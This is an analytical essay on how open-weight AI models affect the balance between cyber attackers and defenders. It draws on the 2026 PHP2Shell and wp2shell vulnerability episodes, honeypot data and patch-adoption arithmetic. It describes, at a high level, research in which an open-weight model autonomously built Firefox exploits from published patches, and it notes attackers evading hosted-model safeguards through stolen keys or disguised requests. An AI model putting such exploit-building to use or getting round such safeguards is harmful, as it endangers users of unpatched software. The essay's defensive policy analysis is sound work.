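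Publishing a safer version doesn't help either, because people can keep using and sharing the old one. The developer's last chance to act is therefore before release. Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights to complete safety work. The delay also gave defenders a little more time.

The defender's feedback loop is weaker but doesn't disappear. A company can still see an attack arriving at its own network, just as a mail provider sees spam without knowing what program wrote it. Large models also need expensive hardware, which many attackers would have to rent, and the owner could cut them off. The attackers could then move the same model file to another host, as spammers did with their servers.

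AISI argues that the lag gives defenders time to prepare with stronger models than attackers can download. Attackers can shorten this time by stealing keys to hosted models or disguising their requests. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agreed with what he took to be the agencies' reasoning, that governments and companies can no longer restrict powerful hacking models to people with good intentions.

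### PHP2Shell

Defenders use AI to find flaws in software before criminals do. In October 2026, this led to an emergency over PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Researchers using AI had found two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. They affected every version since 5.4.0, released in 2012. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a few of PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years, but it had not been fixed.

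News of the flaws leaked before the fix was ready. In OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a set of honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) received the first request that looked like an attack about 16 hours before PHP's developers released the fix on 21 October. Only nine addresses had sent such requests by the end of the first 48 hours.

Like Gmail, large web hosts could protect all their customers at once. Stewart (2026), in *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, announced on the day of the fix that every site hosted by WordPress.com was already safe and that owners didn't need to do anything. A shop that ran its own server had to learn of the update and install it.

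By 26 October, attackers had made many attempts to exploit PHP2Shell with little success, and there were no reports of mass exploitation. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, with the busiest hour so far that morning. The researcher Adel Karimi had recorded 35 successful attacks, but only on decoys he had deliberately made easy to break into. The security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew an earlier statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency.

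The attack's unreliability probably explains much of this. An attack that works on one server may fail on another with different settings, so the attackers needed a version that worked almost everywhere. The security company Trail of Bits apparently had one, which its chief executive described as working on ordinary servers under normal load, but the company kept it private. The attackers made many attempts and got quick feedback, since a successful attack immediately gives them control of the server. But five days weren't enough for them to build a reliable version that others could copy.

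Every day of delay helps defenders because owners keep installing the fix. Suppose owners install it on 20% of the remaining vulnerable servers each day. If attackers have a reliable attack after two days, 64% of the servers are still vulnerable, but if it takes them 14 days, only about 4% are. In practice, some owners never update, so attackers would probably find more targets than this, but the delay still removes most of them.

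The outcome after October is less certain. Ferreira's headline on 4 November described the exploit as ravaging servers. On 23 November, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. But on 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Irei probably wouldn't have asked this if criminals had already taken over websites on a large scale. However, honeypots can't rule out unnoticed break-ins at real companies, which might take months to come to light.

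### When a fix becomes a guide for attackers

Another flaw the same year had a worse outcome. WordPress, the most widely used software for building websites, released a security update on 17 July 2026. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* reports that attackers worked out the flaw from the fix and began testing ELLIO's decoys the next morning. They were exploiting it on a large scale within 48 hours. Wiz's *Exploitation in the Wild of wp2shell* (2026) confirmed real attacks, but removed one address from its list of suspects after finding that it belonged to a legitimate security scanner. Defenders who scan the Internet for vulnerable sites can therefore make a wave of attacks look larger than it is.

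Neither company established how much AI contributed to these attacks, but open-weight models can now do this kind of work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Working offline and without human help, the model built successful attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of a user who visited the attacker's web page (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The same approach failed against Chrome.

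A mass attacker can spread this fixed cost over many victims, just as a spammer can search once for innocent words that get spam past a filter and then use them on many people. At 10,000 visitors, it comes to ten cents each. But the attack stops working on users once they install the update, so Firefox's developers can protect them, without knowing which model the attacker used, by shortening the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

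Finding more flaws also creates more work for the people who fix them. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an exponential rise in reported vulnerabilities and emergency teams under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system is working. That is reasonable as long as fixes reach users before attackers can exploit the flaws. Reactive defence is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks, and PHP2Shell comes closer to these than spam does, because one reliable attack could give criminals control of a huge number of servers before anyone had time to learn from it.

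So far, cheap, high-volume attackers have had little need for new flaws. Sanabria (2026) argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that flaws several years old still bring them enough victims, and that they won't do extra work unless forced to. The FortiGate attacker, for example, got into more than 600 firewalls using only weak passwords. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job for them. If companies close off the old methods, attackers will have more reason to look for new flaws, and stronger open-weight models will make that search cheaper.
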